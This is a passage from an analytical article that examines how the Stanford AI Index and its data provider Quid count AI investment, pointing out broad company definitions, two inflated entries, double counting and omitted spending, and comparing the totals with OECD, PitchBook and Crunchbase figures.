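The totals include companies that few people would call AI companies, such as Citrix, Grupo Sura and GAC Aion. A single mention of AI is enough for Quid's search to include a company, and most large companies could meet that test. Citrix, for example, sold a security tool that used machine learning. Quid counts the full $17.18 billion Citrix deal, however small a part of the business the tool was.

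These three deals total $21.2 billion, or 11% of the 2023 edition's figure for all corporate investment in 2022. A stricter count would also remove Avast, AspenTech and Vivint, bringing the excluded total to $41.1 billion, or 22%. The true share could be higher because the lists cover only the largest deals.

The "focus areas" that Stanford HAI prints beside each deal don't help much in sorting the deals. Only three of the 20 companies on the lists have artificial intelligence as a focus area. Those three include Jahez, a Saudi food delivery company, but not DeepGlint, a Chinese company known for facial recognition.

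There is a reasonable case for a broad definition. A list of pure AI developers would miss a lot of AI work done by companies that sell something else, such as carmakers that develop driver assistance and antivirus firms that train models to spot malicious software. A keyword rule is also easy to apply to 8 million companies, and it doesn't depend on an analyst's opinion of each one.

The weaker part of the method is counting each deal in full. It would be better to count only the part of the price that reflects AI, but companies rarely publish the information needed to estimate it. The keyword rule may also exaggerate growth, because companies have had more reason to mention AI on their websites since ChatGPT came out.

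The problem is probably smaller for recent private investment than for acquisitions, because nearly half of the private investment in 2025 went to generative AI companies, most of which clearly belong in the count.

### Two entries that are wrong

Two of the five largest private investments of 2022 are mistakes.

Stanford HAI lists $1.50 billion for Uali, an Argentine company that inspects oil rigs and wind farms with drones. Uali's own profile sheet lists 1.5 million in capital raised and a value of 10 million before the investment. El Cronista's *Globant invierte en una startup argentina que soluciona los problemas* reports a round of $1.6 million, and *Drone company planning for expansion after landing £1.5m funding* reports one of £1.55 million, which may be the same round. Stanford HAI's figure is about a thousand times too large, probably because someone recorded millions as billions.

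The entry for Idience, a South Korean drug developer, is $2.15 billion. According to *Dong-A, Ildong join hands…R&D synergy and resources secured* (Chon, 2024), Idience raised 15 billion won (about $11 million) in 2022 and 65 billion won (about $48 million) in total between its founding in 2019 and May 2024. The dollar conversions use the exchange rate in BioWorld's *Dong-A ST invests 25B in Ildong subsidiary, inks cancer deal*. The entry is about 45 times that total. The cause of this error is unclear, because the entry is not off by a factor of a thousand.

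Together the two errors add about $3.6 billion, which is 4% of private investment in 2022 and 2% of the total. They matter much more in the detailed figures:

- Uali makes up nearly all of Argentina's $1.52 billion, which put the country tenth in the world for private AI investment, ahead of Australia and Japan.
- Idience makes up 69% of South Korea's $3.10 billion.
- Stanford HAI reported that rounds above $1 billion were the only size category to grow in 2022, from four to six. Without Uali and Idience there were four in both years.

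The chapter's highlights name GAC Aion, Anduril and Celonis as the three largest private investments and leave out Idience and Uali, possibly because someone doubted those two entries at the time. Both stayed in the tables and the country totals. It is unclear whether Quid has since corrected them.

Two errors in a list of five are weak evidence of how common errors are in the rest of the data, because an entry that is far too large rises to the top of any ranking. Smaller errors, and entries that are too low, would be much harder to notice.

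### Are publicly traded companies included?

The totals include deals for publicly traded companies, despite what Our World in Data says. The five largest acquisitions of 2022 were all of publicly traded companies. They total $56.9 billion, or 68% of the $83.35 billion that the 2023 edition gives for acquisitions that year. If Quid had excluded listed companies, the figure could not have been above $26.5 billion. The two largest minority stakes, in Aveva and Grupo Sura, were also in listed companies.

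Therefore, only Quid's description fits the data. Our World in Data's wording would lead readers to think the series measures startup funding, but in some years takeovers of established companies are the largest part of it.

### How much of the total is new money?

At most 63% of the 2025 total was new money for AI companies, because the other 37% was acquisitions, which pay the previous owners. The true share is lower, since minority stakes and parts of some public offerings also pay existing owners.

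Some of the value in the series isn't cash. The price of an acquisition can include debt that the buyer takes over from the target. NRG Energy agreed to pay $2.8 billion for Vivint's shares and to take on about $2.4 billion of its debt, and the deal's $5.54 billion value in the 2022 list only makes sense if Quid counted both. Buyers can also pay with their own shares, as SpaceX did for Anysphere in 2026.

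Anysphere also shows how the series can count one company twice. The $2.3 billion it raised from investors in 2025 belongs under private investment, and SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of the company belongs under acquisitions. Part of what SpaceX bought was whatever Anysphere had built with the $2.3 billion, plus any of it still in the bank. Both entries are correct as records of deals, but their sum overstates the money put into AI, and the error grows as more years are added together.

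A similar thing happens when sellers reinvest. If a venture fund sells an AI company for $1 billion and its backers put the proceeds into new AI startups, the series grows by $2 billion. (This is also the best argument for taking acquisitions seriously as a source of funding. Investors back startups partly because they hope to sell them later.)

Rounds that investors pay in stages cause a smaller problem. If a company announces a round in November and receives most of the money the next year, the series may count the money too early, and if the investors attach conditions, some of it may never arrive. Staged payments don't always run into the next year. OpenAI announced its $40 billion round in March 2025, and SoftBank, the lead investor, finished paying its share that December.

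### What do the totals leave out?

The largest omission is what companies spend on AI internally. Capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is more than all private investment in AI companies that year. The spending included some things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centers were the main reason it grew. It excludes the salaries of these companies' AI researchers.

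An estimate for Europe suggests that the omitted spending could be larger than the series total. *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, cites research that used national accounts to estimate AI-related spending on long-lived assets in the European Union. The estimate for 2023 was up to €294 billion, or about $318 billion, compared with the AI Index's worldwide total of $201 billion that year. The method is experimental and the figure is an upper estimate, so it indicates only the rough scale of the spending.

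The AI Index also leaves out much of the Chinese government's support. China's government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries the state wants to develop, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. By comparison, the AI Index counts $131.8 billion of private investment in Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025.

Leaving out the Chinese guidance funds has little effect on the worldwide total, because their $184 billion comes to less than $8 billion a year when spread evenly over 24 years. It matters more for comparisons between countries, such as the 2026 edition's finding that private AI investment was 23 times larger in the US than in China. Adding the $184 billion to the Chinese figure could count some money twice, because a guidance fund may have joined rounds that Quid had already recorded.

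Some deals look like acquisitions but are structured as licences. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, an AI coding startup, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. In December Nvidia made a $20 billion licensing deal with the chip startup Groq. Neither deal fits any of Quid's four types, and nor does Microsoft's payment to Inflection AI.

PitchBook, which tracks private deals, included Groq in its acquisition figures, according to GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*. Including both deals would raise the AI Index's acquisitions total for 2025 by about 10%, unless Quid has already counted them despite its definitions.

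#### Why not just add capital expenditure?

Adding capital expenditure to the series would count some money twice. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI startup. The startup pays $6 billion of it to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company spends that money on servers. Investment plus capital expenditure comes to $16 billion, but the investors supplied only $10 billion.

OpenAI has signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for computing from Oracle, starting in 2027. Oracle has to build or rent data centers to supply it, and OpenAI will have to pay partly with investors' money unless its revenue grows enough. Money can also return to the companies that invested it. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which rents computing from both of them.

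The overlap is partial because the big technology companies pay for much of their capital expenditure out of profits from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. A cleaner measure would count what is finally bought, such as servers, buildings and researchers' time, regardless of how it is funded. The European estimate does roughly this for long-lived assets.

### How do other counts compare?

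Other counts of private funding for AI companies in 2025 are between 22% and 39% lower than the AI Index's $344.66 billion.

| Count | What it covers | Worldwide ($ billion) | US companies ($ billion) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, with Quid data | Private investment, including debt | 344.66 | 285.88 | 83% |
| PitchBook | Venture capital | about 270 | 222.1 | 82% |
| OECD, with Preqin data | Venture capital | 258.7 | 194 | 75% |
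| Crunchbase and HumanX | Startup funding | 211 | 166 | 79% |

The PitchBook figure is 52.7% of the $512 billion in venture capital that GamesBeat reports for all industries. Çelebi's *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (2026) reports the worldwide figure from Crunchbase and HumanX, an AI conference company, and TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) reports their US figure.

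One reason for the gaps is that Quid's definition of private investment includes private equity and debt as well as venture capital, and private equity and debt tend to come in large amounts. The deal counts fit this explanation. The OECD reports an average AI deal of $35.8 million, which implies roughly 7,200 deals, while the AI Index counts 5,505 deals averaging $66.5 million. So the AI Index's total is higher because its deals are larger, not because Quid finds more startups.

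Nearly all of the difference is in the US. For companies elsewhere, the OECD's total is about $6 billion higher than the AI Index's.

A few very large deals can also explain much of the gap between two totals. The OECD, using Preqin data, puts the five largest deals of 2025 at nearly $63 billion. But three deals alone add up to $67.3 billion: OpenAI's $40 billion round, Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale and Anthropic's $13 billion round. Preqin must have left out at least one of them or recorded it at a lower value.

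The totals depend just as much on which companies count as AI. The OECD put AI's share of all venture capital in 2025 at 61%, PitchBook put it at 52.7%, and Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) put it at "more than a quarter." Estimates for generative AI differ even more, with the AI Index reporting $170.9 billion and the OECD $35.3 billion. The OECD's figure is smaller than OpenAI's round alone, so it can't include all of that round.

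The definitions also change the trend. In the AI Index, private investment in 2025 was 2.4 times its 2021 level. In the OECD's count, it barely changed, from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $258.7 billion in 2025, which is a fall of about 15% after adjusting for US inflation. The OECD's figure for 2021 is far above the AI Index's $145.4 billion, but its figure for 2025 is far below the AI Index's.

Self-driving and other transport companies probably account for part of this. They were the largest group in the OECD's count from 2012 to 2022, with $147.4 billion in total, and their funding has since weakened. The AI Index includes some of these companies too, so the explanation is incomplete.

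The counts differ less on the recent recovery. Between 2023 and 2025, funding for AI companies grew 3.3-fold in the AI Index, 3.2-fold in the Crunchbase and HumanX count, and 2.1-fold in the OECD's.
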